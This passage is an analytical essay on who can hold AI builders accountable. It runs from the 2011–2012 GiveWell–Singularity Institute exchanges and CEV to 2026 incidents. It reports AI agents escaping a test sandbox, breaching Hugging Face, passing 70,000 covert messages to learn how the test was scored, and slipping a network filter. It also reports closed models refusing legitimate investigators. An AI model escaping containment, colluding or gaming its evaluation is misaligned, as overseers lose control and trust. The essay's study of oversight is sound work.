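Tallinn agreed that a machine that merely follows orders would be unsafe because people could misuse it, but he thought its makers would be tempted to let it act and improve itself. Research on Friendliness would not protect anyone from the owner of such a machine. Karnofsky thought the machine would be safe if its owner had good intentions and, in particular, let other people place checks on him. A closed team would have to accept such checks before it had the machine, because afterwards it might be strong enough to refuse them.

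Which danger is greater therefore depends on what an AI can do. Police, software companies and hospitals can limit much of the harm that outsiders do with today's models. If a single group controlled an AGI that could overpower governments, nobody else could limit what the group did. But such an AGI would also be the most dangerous kind to publish, so the risk of one group controlling it is a better argument for dividing control among several institutions than for giving everyone the code.

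### Would a design such as CEV restrain the builders?

Yudkowsky's answer to the fear that a closed team would impose its own wishes was Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV). Under CEV, the AGI would follow what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, so its builders would get no more say than anybody else. His 2004 paper listed avoiding hijacking humanity's destiny among the aims of the design. If people trusted the design, they would also have less reason to fight over who built the AGI.

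This is a serious answer to the charge that the institute wanted to rule the world, but it describes what the builders intend. Outsiders would need to check that the program extrapolates people's wishes, that it counts everyone, and that the version they inspected is the one the team launches. A small change could be enough to cheat. If the program gave each of its ten builders a billion times the weight of anyone else, they would outvote the rest of humanity.

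CEV is also unusually hard to check by its results. The AGI is supposed to do things that people would approve of only if they were wiser, so even an honest version may surprise or upset them. A dishonest version would too, and its owners could claim that wiser people would approve. Yudkowsky's "Last Judge", who could switch the AGI off, might catch a mistake, but if the team chose the judge, the public would still be relying on the team.

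A team might also sincerely plan to use CEV while AGI was far away, then decide to launch something simpler once a rival was close behind. Publishing the design in advance would let outsiders criticise it, but they could not confirm that the team had followed it.

### What GiveWell could and could not judge

GiveWell's dealings with the Singularity Institute show how hard it was for even a determined outsider to evaluate such a team. When Karnofsky interviewed its staff in February 2011, they readily told him about the institute's finances and activities. According to the published notes (Karnofsky, 2011), the institute spent around $500,000 a year and paid Yudkowsky about $80,000. It was still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project, which might later cost several million dollars a year.

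Karnofsky could not tell whether the institute's staff were the right people for the job. He asked for achievements that would impress someone outside the field, such as patents or products that sold. The institute replied that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI in general could be dangerous and "work directly against our mission". He suggested that it work in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, where success would bring in money and the institute would be judged by something other than its own opinion.

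The institute's caution looks better in hindsight. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Research on translation turned out to be a major step towards more general AI, so a rule of publishing only in harmless areas would have been difficult to apply. Karnofsky's request was still reasonable, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether an institute is withholding impressive work for safety reasons or has none.

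Karnofsky raised this with Tallinn in May, saying he was "largely struggling for a way to evaluate the SIAI team". Tallinn answered that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch for them as very intelligent and immersed in the problem they were working on. His testimony was useful, but he was a donor, and Karnofsky could not check it without similar access to the team. Tallinn also said that he knew little about the institute's research output.

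In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky attributes his disagreement with Tallinn more to philosophy and to expectations about how people would use AI than to computer science, so seeing secret code would not have ended it. For example, Karnofsky expected developers to use an AI only as an adviser until they were very confident that it was safe to let it act, while Tallinn expected competition to push them beyond that.

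Karnofsky's review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), recommended against donating. He thought the institute's plan to release a powerful AGI on the basis of an untested theory was more dangerous than ordinary software development. Because he could not watch the team build anything, he judged it partly by its management. The 2009 theft had cost the institute about 22 per cent of that year's budget, and he had not seen it give a satisfactory public explanation. He also thought it had avoided tests that might have shown whether its staff were as rational as they believed.

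Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's review and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. In the discussion under the review, someone on the institute's side replied that it was improving rapidly and "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Outside criticism therefore had some effect without any release of code, because the institute needed donations and GiveWell could discourage them. A project with a billionaire backer or a profitable product could more easily ignore such a review.

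Dario Amodei joined the May call and doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were the right concepts. Both he and Karnofsky had found organisations developing AI hard to judge from outside. Amodei later co-founded one, Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025.

### The closed laboratories of 2026

Anthropic had promised in its public Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reasoning resembles the race model, in which a team that takes more care than a close rival is likely to lose. Because the promise was public, everyone could see that the company had changed it. But outsiders could not hold the company to the original, and access to Claude's code would not have enabled them to.

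Keeping its models' code secret did not keep the danger inside OpenAI that summer, and the company did not know what its own systems were doing. In July it was testing how well AI agents could hack with their safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in their one connection to the internet, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before OpenAI contacted it, and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

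OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published fuller reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the main aim seemed to have been to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had said the agents were after the answers. Access to internal records therefore let outsiders correct the public account, but only six weeks after the event.

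OpenAI disclosed later incidents at different speeds. By 25 September it had reported that an agent got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot five days earlier. That month it also disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. Anthropic had a similar delay, announcing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. These dates do not prove that either company hid anything, since it may take weeks to discover and understand an incident. But unless the victim spoke first, the public had to rely on the company to find the incident and decide when to report it.

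The Hugging Face attack, carried out by a closed laboratory's agents, also gave supporters of open weights a strong example. When investigators outside the laboratory asked leading closed models to help reconstruct the attack, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Help Net Security reports that the team instead used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

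An open letter dated 24 July and signed by 235 companies argued that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that OpenAI signed late. Amodei replied that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, but that openness does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He wanted rigorous tests before release to determine whether a particular model increased the risk. The letter is right about detection, but publishing a model's weights would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing during a private test. Finding that out would have required access to the company's records while the test was running.

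This is roughly what embedded evaluators are meant to provide. On 12 September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Their presence would be a permanent version of the supervised inspection that a LessWrong commenter suggested in 2010. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

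Evaluators could make closed laboratories much more accountable, depending on the terms they work under. If the company can dismiss them or veto what they publish, they are closer to consultants than to representatives of the public. They also need authority to act on what they find. An evaluator reading the agents' messages in July might have noticed the attack before Hugging Face did, but would still have had to persuade someone at OpenAI to shut the agents down.
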